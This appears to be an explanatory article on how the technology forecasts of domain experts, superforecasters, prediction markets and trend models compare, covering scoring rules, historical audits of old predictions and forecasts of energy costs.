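# When laypeople or markets have beaten domain experts on technology forecasts

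## Who counts as an expert, and how forecasts are scored

Technology forecasting means predicting what a technology will be able to do, what it will cost or how widely people will use it, and by when. Governments, investors and companies have usually asked the people who study or build a technology for these forecasts. Forecasts also come from betting markets, generalists with a good forecasting record, polls of the public, and trend lines drawn through past data. Researchers have checked many of these forecasts against what happened, and the specialists have not always been the most accurate. Whose forecasts to trust has become a pressing question for artificial intelligence, where informed people disagree by decades about when "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, will arrive.

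Whether outsiders have "beaten the experts" depends a good deal on who counts as an expert and on how one measures a forecast's accuracy.

### The forecasters

A domain expert is a person with professional or research standing in the field a question is about. A professor of machine learning is a domain expert on next year's scores on an AI benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems), but has no special standing on how fast hospitals will buy the software. A radiologist knows the hospital but may know little about the software. People who work in a trade that a technology affects are therefore experts on some questions about it and outsiders on others. Studies often don't make this distinction clearly. US intelligence analysts, for instance, chose their own questions in an internal market. A commenter on the review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities,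 Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting there on the price of the rouble.

Lab insiders are domain experts who work at a company building the most capable AI and see results before release. Most surveys include few of them. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed in regular waves since mid-2025, began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. Only 20 of the industry group worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, according to *Introducing LEAP*. That is about 6% of the experts, so the panel's "expert median" is weak evidence of what insiders believe.

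Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers picked for their top accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a tournament funded by US intelligence agencies, gave the label to the top 2% of its participants each year. It chose them only by their accuracy rank at the end of a season, which lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). A superforecaster may know no chemistry but has a tested forecasting record, whereas laypeople have neither a record nor standing in the field.

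Traders in prediction markets are harder to classify as experts or laypeople. They buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and a price of 70 cents for a contract that pays one dollar can be read as a 70% probability. Anyone may trade, and Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, note that participants are self-selected and typically lack training in epidemiology. Still, the price should not be treated as the opinion of ordinary people. According to Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026), Theis Ingerslev Jensen and co-authors traced the accuracy of prices on Polymarket, a large prediction market, to about 3% of its traders.

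"The public" tends to be a select group in these studies. LEAP's 1,400 members of the public are largely people who had been especially engaged in earlier research, and the Forecasting Research Institute reweighted the group to match the US population. AI systems are also being tested as forecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that 17 entries ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for ForecastBench, an ongoing test of machine forecasting.

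### How a question resolves

Before a forecast can be scored, someone has to determine what happened, which forecasters call resolving the question. A usable question names an event, a deadline and a source that will determine the answer, and many forecasts from past decades lack all three. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked at old forecasts of ten years or more, and the first obstacle was that they were often worded too vaguely to judge.

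Even carefully worded questions sometimes have to be annulled. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Metaculus, a forecasting platform that pools probability estimates without trading, has annulled about 8% of its questions. In a sample of 100 questions written by the paper's own system, three needed annulling, one of them because a US government shutdown had stopped the collection of the data it depended on.

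No official source will announce that artificial general intelligence exists, so LEAP settles such questions by a panel vote. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question that resolves "yes" if more than half of the panel agrees that a commercial system meets a written definition. Forecasters therefore have to predict the panel's judgment as well as the technology. This format has led to misreadings. In an early wave, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say, in 2030, that a "rapid progress" scenario fitted the world best. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of the scenario, and changed the wording after readers objected. An expected share of the vote can differ from the probability of winning it, so a candidate whom pollsters expect to take 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

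### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should occur. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, checked 85 rain forecasts this way in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It rained in 7% of the cases where the forecaster had given rain less than a 20% chance, but in only half of the cases where the forecaster had given it 80% or more.

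A team under the psychologist Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University has since done the same for about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes the main finding that events with a forecast probability of p% happened about p% of the time. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, adds that calibration was already good early on, when information was scarce. However, probabilities tended to be too high on technology and military conflict and too low on elections, according to Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *A Study from Tel Aviv University*. The overall result therefore does not fully apply to technology.

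Calibration is also a weak test on its own. About 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve "yes". A person who answered 30% to every question would be almost perfectly calibrated without showing any knowledge of the individual questions.

### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score avoids that weakness. For a single question it is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

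Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always forecasting 50% earns 0.25. (Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so older scores run from 0 to 2.) A major advantage of the score is that forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

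The average score over many questions can be split in a similar way. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, takes 64 predictions, 30 of which came true, with an average score of 0.199. Poor calibration adds 0.012, and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones subtracts 0.061. The remaining 0.249 is the share of events that happened times the share that did not, which depends on the questions and not on the forecaster.

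The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Reversing the sign, so that lower is better, gives the log loss, which is −ln(*p*) when an event given probability *p* occurs. It is strictly proper too, but it treats small probabilities very differently. For example, suppose forecaster A gives an event a 2% chance and forecaster B gives it 9%.

| Forecast | Brier score, event happens | Log loss, event happens | Brier score, event does not happen | Log loss, event does not happen |
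|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2% | 0.960 | 3.91 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| B: 9% | 0.828 | 2.41 | 0.0081 | 0.09 |

If the event happens, B wins on either measure, but how large the win looks depends on which one is used. B's Brier score is 14% lower than A's, which looks like a narrow win between two bad forecasts. B's log loss is 38% lower, because B gave the event four and a half times the probability that A did. These numbers are close to a real case. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached that level in July 2025.

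Statisticians disagree about which score to trust for rare events. *The problem with the Brier score* compares forecasts of 0% and 25% for an event with a true chance of 10%. On average the Brier score ranks the 0% forecast higher because 0 is closer to 10 than 25 is, even though that forecast rules out something that happens one time in ten. Under the log score, the 0% forecast receives an infinite penalty the first time the event occurs. Critics find that excessive, but *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) recommends the log score for rare events such as drought in the UK, and *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) reserves the Brier score for situations where overconfidence is less dangerous. A single careless forecast can also ruin a good record under the log score. If an event forecast at 0.1% occurs, it adds 6.9 to the total penalty, about as much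 as 65 successful forecasts at 90%.

### What averaging does

If three people give an event probabilities of 20%, 40% and 90%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.01, an average of 0.337. The average of their forecasts, 50%, gets a better score of 0.25, even though nobody has learned anything new.

The gain follows from algebra. The average of the individual scores always equals the score of the average forecast plus the variance of the forecasts, here 0.25 + 0.087. So whenever people disagree, the average forecast scores better than they do on average, whatever the outcome. It doesn't always beat the best forecaster, but nobody knows beforehand who that will be. Here, the person who said 90% did far better than the group.

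An aggregate forecast combines many forecasts into one, using a mean, a median or a market price. In the XPT, the median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual participants. A market or a crowd can therefore beat a single expert through averaging alone, even if its members know less than the expert, so a fair test compares its forecast with an aggregate of experts' forecasts.

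### Conditions for a fair comparison

A claim that laypeople or markets beat experts is meaningful only if both sides answered the same questions on the same date and their answers were pooled by the same method. There must also be enough questions that don't all depend on one trend. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions.

Scores on different questions aren't directly comparable because some questions are easier. A person with no skill who always says 5% gets a Brier score of about 0.05 on events that happen 5% of the time, while one who always says 50% gets 0.25 on events that happen half the time. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, warns against comparing Brier scores across different samples for this reason. Participants who choose their own questions can also improve their scores by picking easy ones. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) corrects for this by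 measuring each forecast against the others on the same question. ForecastBench instead adjusts for question difficulty, using a method described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Some questions are too easy or too hard for anyone to show skill. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) gives the examples of seeing that North Korea posed a greater proliferation risk than Ireland, which was easy, and naming the US president 25 years ahead, which is hopeless.

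Forecast dates matter because later forecasters know more. LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, included a question on the length of software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but on May 8 the testing group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Panelists who answered after that could look up most of the answer, unlike those who had answered in April. For the same reason, a market price from December can't be fairly compared with an expert survey from the spring.

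The popular claim that superforecasters outperformed US intelligence analysts by 30% is misleading because the two groups' forecasts were pooled differently. technicalities and colleagues found that the underlying study compared the analysts' internal market with the Good Judgment Project's best statistical pool. That pool gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1, and the researchers singled it out after seeing the scores. It also drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters. When each side used a market, they did about equally well. Results also depend on who is included in the pool. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a contest between professional forecasters and AI programs, a team of the ten best programs finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 finished 12.08 behind.

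Bosse and colleagues note that it takes many questions to tell a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. If the true chance is 70%, the better forecaster's Brier score is better by an average of 0.01 per question, but that difference has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The average lead reaches twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck, only after about 340 independent questions. Questions are often far from independent. For example, forecasts about several AI benchmarks over the same two years all depend on how fast language models improve. A forecaster who guesses that rate correctly will do well on every benchmark, but this is in effect only one correct forecast.

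### Two baselines

A useful forecaster should beat two rules that need no judgement. One is to predict no change, so a quantity stays where it is, or an event that has not happened still does not happen. The other is to extrapolate the trend by continuing the past rate of change. LEAP's experts, for example, expected US white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, whereas extrapolating the trend gives 6.8%. If the trend holds, relying on their knowledge of AI will have given them a worse forecast than extrapolating would have.

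A trend-line forecast depends on what kind of trend the forecaster assumes. If a cost fell from 100 to 80 last year, a straight line takes it to zero in four more years, while a steady fall of 20% a year takes it to 33. In a fair test, the forecaster chooses between them before the outcome is known.

A forecaster's contribution is then measured as the percentage by which their score improves on the baseline's. Brier's paper already compared forecasts with a constant one. In his worked example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, so the best constant forecast, 30%, would have scored 0.42 on his scale. Nobody could have known beforehand that 30% would be best, and forecasting a long-run average of, say, 20% each time would have scored 0.44. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, a 57% improvement on the long-run average's score.

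Technology forecasters have often done less well. In 2022 technicalities and colleagues were 95% confident that good forecasters beat simple models. But when the first 38 questions of the XPT resolved, individual participants had not beaten a baseline that assumed no change or one that extended the past trend. Their pooled median did slightly better than the no-change baseline, though the evidence was weak, and did not beat the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the choice of questions explains some of this result, because many were about unlikely events that did not occur or slow-moving quantities that continued on trend. Dudley and Magdaleno report that prediction markets on infectious disease also did worse than simple baselines.

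## Old technology predictions graded decades later

People published predictions about technology long before forecasting tournaments existed, and researchers have since checked how many came true. Many looked twenty or thirty years ahead, much further than tournament questions usually do. They are also harder to grade, because experts and outsiders seldom answered the same question and few predictions came with a probability. Without one, a grader can mark a prediction right or wrong but can't calculate a Brier score.

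### Wise's 1,556 predictions

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, made one of the largest comparisons of experts with other people. He checked predictions that Americans had made between 1890 and 1940 about new technology and its effects against what had happened since. Armstrong (1980) gives the number of predictions as 1,556 in *The Seer-Sucker Theory*. Wise compared forecasters by whether they had any technical expertise and whether they had it in the field they were writing about. He also separated predictions of change from predictions of no change, and predictions about a technology from predictions about its consequences.

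Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on their way to coming true. This standard is lenient, since a prediction from 1900 could still count as on its way three-quarters of a century later. But a success rate below half isn't necessarily bad, because most predictions name one outcome out of many. Predictions that nothing would change did about as well as predictions of change. Predictions about the effects of technology did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself. Engineers have no obvious advantage over anyone else in predicting those effects.

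Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise, and unrelated to expertise in the particular field. Wise concluded that "one expert (or non-expert) appears to be as good a predictor as another."

Armstrong read the same study differently, reporting that people with experience in the relevant field seemed to do slightly better than those outside it. Wise's conclusion should carry more weight because he graded the predictions himself, while Armstrong only summarised the study in two sentences. But Armstrong was arguing that expertise is nearly useless, so he had no reason to exaggerate the experts' success.

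The two readings may also differ less than they seem to. Suppose that half of the predictions came from people in the field and that 45% of all predictions came true. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to five percentage points between the two halves, so a real advantage of three or four points could look like no relationship to one reader and a slight edge to another. Chance could produce a larger gap if the same few people made many of the predictions, but an advantage of twenty points would have been hard to miss.

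The outsiders did no better than the experts under either reading. Wise's non-experts also weren't typical laypeople, because his sample includes only published predictions.

### Armstrong's curve

Armstrong, who studied forecasting methods, used Wise's result in a much broader argument. His "seer-sucker theory" holds that however strong the evidence against seers, "suckers will pay for the existence of seers." He drew the relationship between expertise and accuracy as a curve that climbs steeply, then goes flat at a minimal level of knowledge, which he thought people could reach quickly and easily. A dotted line bends downwards from that point, because he suspected that people who feel very expert may be less attentive to evidence against their views. He advised hiring the cheapest expert.

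He applied the theory only to forecasts of change, and thought that experts could be very useful for assessing the current situation.

One experiment he cites closely fits the curve. The psychologist Austin Grigg had psychologists with doctorates, psychology trainees and undergraduates listen to ten-minute interviews with three clients and predict how each client would fill out three personality tests. The trainees did as well as the psychologists with doctorates, and both groups did significantly better than the undergraduates.

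Most of Armstrong's other evidence comes from finance. For example, the economist Alfred Cowles examined 255 editorials by a *Wall Street Journal* editor with a reputation for successful forecasting. The editor forecast 90 changes in the stock market between 1902 and 1929 and got 45 right. But stock prices are a special case, because if investors already know what the experts know, the price reflects it, and even a very knowledgeable analyst will struggle to predict the next move. An engineer's knowledge of which battery designs have failed stays useful even when others share it.

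Only two of the studies Armstrong discusses, Wise's and a 1950 experiment by Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick, clearly concern technology. He lists both among three exceptions in which experts did a little better (the third was about football scores). The technology studies therefore give the theory the least support, although they are consistent with his view that the gain from expertise is small. Armstrong acknowledged that nobody knew under what conditions the theory holds, and that it might not apply to every area.

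### The same questions for experts and laypeople

Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick avoided one weakness of Wise's method by giving everyone the same questions. Sackman describes the experiment in *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Twenty-six people, from senior professionals to laypeople, forecast 152 social and technological events and took a test of general knowledge about science and current social problems. On short-term predictions, the better-informed half averaged 56% and the other half 50%.

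Sackman calculated that this difference was not statistically significant. Armstrong, however, reports that 26 experts forecast 123 events and that there was a small but significant correlation between expertise and accuracy. The two men may have used different parts of the data, different tests, or both. A correlation uses every person's score, while splitting people into two halves ignores the differences within each half. In either case the advantage was modest. The experiment also provides little evidence about specialists forecasting in their own field, because the test measured general knowledge.

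According to the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), the experiment helped to inspire the Delphi method, which researchers developed mainly in the 1950s and 1960s at RAND, a research organisation that served the US Air Force. In a Delphi study, each panelist answers a questionnaire privately. The organiser then shows the panel a summary of the answers, typically the median and the spread, and asks everyone to reconsider. The answers usually move closer together after two or three more rounds. The panelists stay anonymous, so nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in public.

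By 1974 organisations around the world had published hundreds of Delphi studies. Sackman reviewed about 150 of them for RAND, which had developed the method, and recommended that governments and companies stop using it until someone had validated it. One of his main objections was that expert panels often gave much the same answers as laypeople.

Sackman's most relevant example is Bedford's 1972 study of future communication services in the home. Bedford gave a long questionnaire to 25 housewives and to 26 experts in fields such as communications and consumer behaviour, and found "remarkably few differences" between them. Sackman also asked his own graduate students to rank the events in a 1964 Delphi study by Gordon and Helmer in the order in which they would happen. The typical student's ranking correlated at about 0.70 with the experts' ranking, roughly how well Delphi judgments agree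 with each other. Sackman warned that the exercise was informal and that the students answered about six years after the experts.

Both examples measure agreement, not accuracy. Two groups may give similar answers because both are right or because both picked up the same ideas from newspapers and magazines. Gordon and Helmer's panel was also a poor standard, and a student who matched it perfectly would have been wrong most of the time. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 61 forecasts by expert panels, nearly all of them from this 1964 study, and found that only 10 had come true close to the predicted date.

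Sackman had less evidence about accuracy, and it came from outside technology. In a 1966 dissertation, Campbell had groups make short-term forecasts of 16 economic indicators. Individuals' confidence in their answers had almost no relationship with their accuracy. But the group with more professional experience had the more accurate median 20 times, compared with 10 for the less experienced group, with two ties. Sackman called this result marginal because it missed the usual threshold for significance. It still favours the experienced group, and a study this small could easily fail to detect a real advantage. Sackman was right that nobody had demonstrated a large benefit from expertise, but he had weaker grounds for concluding that expertise makes no difference.

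An earlier RAND experiment gave slightly more support to the idea that people can judge how much they know. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, gave short-range prediction questions to eight groups of about 20 students and graduates. The groups' ratings of their own knowledge matched their accuracy significantly better on these questions than on factual questions from an almanac.

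Rowe (2001) later defended the Delphi method, concluding that Delphi groups are substantially more accurate than individual experts or ordinary meetings, and somewhat more accurate than a simple average of forecasts from people who never interact. Part of the advantage over individuals comes from averaging, which benefits any group. Rowe also recommended panels of 5 to 20 experts with different kinds of knowledge; close colleagues tend to share the same errors.

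### Are top specialists too optimistic?

Many Delphi surveys ask panelists to rate their own expertise on each question, so researchers can compare leading specialists with panelists who know the subject less well. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, made this comparison using a German survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. Panelists who rated their expertise higher were more optimistic. Among those who gave themselves the top rating, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or public administration. Tichy thought specialists were too involved in their subject and underestimated how hard it is to turn an invention into a working product and get people to adopt it. He recommended that panels include people with a range of expertise and employers.

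Tichy showed that top specialists were more optimistic than other panelists, but he could not yet show that they were wrong, because most of the outcomes were still unknown. According to ITAS's *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003), the Austrian survey generally looked 15 years ahead, so its forecasts could not be graded until about 2013.

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts overall, but not for those made by expert panels. Of the 58 panel forecasts in the statistical analysis, only 19 had come true, which suggests serious over-optimism. Yet those 19 events had happened about six years earlier, on average, than the experts expected. That average leaves out the 39 events that had not happened,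 so it doesn't reflect the panels' over-optimism about them.

### What the large audits counted as right

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* listed 100 technical innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century. In the best-known audit, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel grade the list, and the panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts correct. About 80% of those on computers and communication were right, compared with under 50% in every other field. The judges gave high marks to the forecasts of satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread business use of computers, and low marks to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

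Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts on their list. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) estimates that about 45% came true and concludes that they were probably hugely overconfident. He notes that nobody asked other informed people in 1967 about the same 100 innovations, so it is hard to say how good 45% is. The result is also an imperfect test of domain experts, because Kahn was a well-known nuclear strategist who had become a professional futurist, and no two authors could specialize in everything from lasers to hibernation.

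Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report much better results. They asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade 81 forecasts for 2020 from 1990s publications, with partial credit for those that were partly right. The average grade was 0.76 out of 1. Again, forecasts about information, such as sensors and command systems, did better than those about physical things, such as guns and vehicles (0.87 against 0.65).

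These audits can't be ranked by their headline numbers, because each counted something different as success.

| Audit | Forecasts | Years ahead | Result | What counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 33 | About 45% right | Judges' average grade was "good" or better |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | 1 to 10 | 38–39% right | Event happened close to the predicted year |
| Fye and colleagues | (same set) | 11 or more | 14% right | Event happened close to the predicted year |
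| Mullins | 435 | 10 or more | 35% right | Event happened close to the predicted year |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 30 | Average grade 0.76 | Technology existed by 2020, with partial credit |

Fye and colleagues, like Mullins, count a forecast as "close" if it is off by no more than 30% of its length. A prediction made in 1980 that an invention will arrive in 2000 succeeds if it arrives between 1994 and 2006, but fails if it arrives in 1990. Kott and Perconti would count the 1990 arrival as a success, even if the invention existed only as a tested prototype in one country. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 14% and 76%. It doesn't explain why long-range forecasts did so much better in Mullins's audit than in the earlier one. The same firm carried out both audits with the same rule, so the choice of documents must matter a great deal.

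Kott and Perconti's five sources were a newsmagazine article, a report from a defence think tank, a project by Army officers, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, and a thriller by Ralph Peters, who was an Army intelligence officer. On some questions the sources contradict each other. O'Hanlon expected no electromagnetic guns on ground or air vehicles by 2020, whereas the novel has one on a gunship. Kott and Perconti decided against comparing the forecasters, partly because it would be unfair to judge a novel by its accuracy and partly because they had removed the forecasters' caveats. They also acknowledge the more serious limitation that they did not count the important technologies that all five sources failed to foresee.

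A forecast's subject seems to have mattered more than who made it. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its rising performance and falling costs were already apparent in 1967, so a forecaster could get much right by assuming that these trends would continue.

Mullins's comparison of methods appears to support this. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48% of the time, against 16% for expert panels, a difference too large to be explained by luck in the individual forecasts. However, the panel forecasts came almost entirely from one study, while the trend forecasts came from three documents on very different subjects. Half of the trend forecasts were United Nations projections of urban and rural population. A city's population changes slowly and fairly regularly, so it is much easier to extrapolate than the arrival date of an invention that doesn't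 exist yet. A fair test would have given both methods the same questions. Specialists at NASA and the United Nations also drew the trend lines, so the comparison is between two ways of using experts.

Two other conclusions from these audits are less well supported than they sound. Fye and colleagues inferred that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when, because more of the events that experts predicted had occurred. The pattern was reversed in Mullins's sample, where about a third of the panel forecasts had come true, whether on time or not, compared with two-thirds of the trend forecasts. Mullins also states that every method did better than random guessing, which would succeed 21% of the time, but the expert panels were right slightly less often than that. There were too few forecasts to tell whether this was bad luck, and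 the statistical test could only detect methods that were clearly worse than guessing.

### Rutherford, Newcomb and H. G. Wells

Popular accounts of expert error rely much more on anecdotes than on systematic checks of past forecasts. One favourite is that Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933. H. G. Wells had already imagined atomic power and atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, and the first nuclear reactor was running by the end of 1942.

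This is a weak example of a layman beating the experts, because domain experts disagreed with each other and Wells, a well-read novelist, happened to follow the right one. He took the idea from the chemist Frederick Soddy, a former collaborator of Rutherford's, and dedicated the novel to Soddy's book on radium. Another physicist, Leo Szilard, was the quickest to prove Rutherford wrong, thinking of the nuclear chain reaction within days of Rutherford's remark.

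The other favourite example is Simon Newcomb, an astronomer and one of the most famous American scientists of his time. He argued in the early 1900s that a practical flying machine would probably have to wait for some new discovery, and the Wright brothers flew in December 1903. The Wrights were the domain experts in this case. They had no degrees and made bicycles for a living, but they had spent years flying gliders and had tested wing shapes in their own wind tunnel. They could be too pessimistic as well, and Wilbur later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for another fifty years.

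The *Wilson Quarterly*'s *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports an assessment by Paul Crabtree, a retired US government analyst, of the dozens of predictions in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901). About 80% were at least partly right. Wells foresaw that most people would travel in their own road vehicles and that cities would spread enormously. But he also thought that greater New York would grow to 40 million people, about twice the actual number. He gave the aeroplane only a footnote, and he wrote that he couldn't imagine submarines doing much except suffocating their crews.

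Wells was one of many novelists, and people remember him because he was often right. According to SF Encyclopedia, a mad scientist in Robert Cromie's *The Crack of Doom* (1895) claims that one grain of matter holds enough energy to lift 100,000 tons nearly two miles. Einstein's formula of 1905 gives a figure about twice as large. That is remarkably close for a book published before the discovery of radioactivity, but it was presumably luck, since with enough novels about doomsday machines, one will contain roughly the right number. Science fiction about atomic energy became much more accurate in the early 1940s, after physicists had published the discovery of nuclear fission.

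Stories about outsiders who beat experts can be misleading. Suppose an expert and an outsider answer the same 1,000 questions, the expert gets 60% right, the outsider gets 40% right, and their errors are unrelated. The expert will be right and the outsider wrong on about 360 questions, and the reverse will happen on about 160. A book that covered only those 160 would make the outsider look like the better forecaster.

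Lists of blunders often include non-experts. A typical one, *Bad Tech Predictions*, includes the economist Paul Krugman on the internet and the newspaper columnist David Pogue on whether Apple would make a phone, alongside executives such as Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer. The direction of the errors also depends on who collects them. Newcomb and Rutherford are examples of experts who were too sceptical. Cuth (2026), in *Eighty-two named predictions. Most of them aged badly*, collects confident predictions with a deadline and concludes that smart people consistently expect hard technologies too soon. Both kinds of error occur, but a collection built around one can't show which is more common.

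Isaac Asimov's reputation as a forecaster has the same problem. In 2014 the press praised his 1964 essay describing the world fifty years ahead, although Kott and Perconti knew of no quantitative check of it. The Center for Inquiry (1997) describes another set of his predictions, none of which came true.

That second study compared experts with psychics and counted misses as well as hits for both groups. The experts were right 16% of the time and the psychics 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Including partial hits, the experts led by 35% to 14%, which was statistically significant. Psychics are a weak comparison group, though, and the experts were still wrong about most things. The psychics also made nearly twice as many predictions each, so the average psychic could still point to almost one full hit, compared with just over one for the average expert.

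## Forecasts of energy costs

Energy is one of the best fields for checking technology forecasts because companies and public agencies record the cost of solar panels, wind turbines and power stations every year. With these records, researchers can compare forecasts from experts and simple formulas for the same technology over the same years, which they could not do in the audits of older predictions.

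### The experience curve

The best-known formula is the experience curve, or Wright's law. It links the cost of a technology to the total amount that manufacturers have ever produced:

cost = *a* × *Q*^(−*b*)

Here *Q* is cumulative production, *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *b* determines how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of *Q* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). If costs fall by 20% per doubling, 2^(−*b*) equals 0.8 and *b* is about 0.32. After three doublings, the cost is 0.8³, or about 51%, of its starting value.

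The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. RMI, an American energy research organisation, puts the rate for solar panels at 24% between 1975 and 2019. At that rate, ten doublings cut the cost by about 94%. This pattern doesn't prove that making more panels makes them cheaper, since cheaper panels also sell better.

In a rival formula, based on Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. When production grows at a steady rate, the two formulas give the same forecast. For example, if production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by about 7% a year under either formula. The forecasts differ only when growth speeds up or slows down.

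A forecaster who uses the experience curve must also predict production, and a bad production forecast will make the cost forecast wrong even if the learning rate is right. Gambhir (2021) points out that the learning rate may also change as a technology matures. Shortages of materials or physical limits on efficiency could also stop costs from falling.

### Experts against models

The main alternative is expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of future costs and their probabilities. Specialists may know about designs still in the laboratory, which cost records don't include.

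*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared expert and model forecasts with actual 2019 costs for six technologies. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists these as nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolyser (a device that splits water to make hydrogen). For each technology, the paper used four models, based on production or time, to produce forecasts as of various past years.

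The models did better than the experts. Their 5th to 95th percentile ranges, which should have contained the actual cost about 90% of the time, contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. But for five of the six technologies, both methods' median forecasts were higher than the actual cost.

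Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that new policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. A formula fitted to past costs can't account for a subsidy that no government has yet adopted, and the experts didn't foresee the effects of these changes either.

The models' score of five out of six is weaker evidence than it seems, because the six tests are not independent. Two of the technologies are kinds of wind power and two are electrolysers. The longest forecast also covered only ten years, and CMCC reports that the researchers warned against concluding that models are better in general.

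The experts also had to forecast without knowing the outcome, while the researchers ran the models once it was known. Even a model that uses only old data can benefit from hindsight if its designer knows which kind of formula worked. Baumgartner, Way and colleagues, in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, warn that forecasters in this field often fit models too closely to the data or select the data badly. Simple formulas are less prone to overfitting than elaborate ones. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, used a method that researchers had tested on past data for more than 50 technologies.

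### The wind experts of 2015

One of the largest elicitations was a 2015 survey of 163 wind specialists, which Wiser, Jenni and colleagues (2016) described in *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*. The specialists gave low, middle and high estimates of the cost of electricity over a wind farm's lifetime, including construction and finance. Each thought there was only a 10% chance that the cost would fall below their low estimate.

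Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021), in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs by 2050*, compared the experts' forecasts with the first five years of results. Costs had fallen by 28–36% for onshore wind and 28–49% for offshore wind, both further than the typical expert's low estimate. The experts had correctly predicted that bigger turbines would save the most, but turbines grew faster than they expected. Nearly half the growth they had forecast for 2014 to 2030 had happened by 2019.

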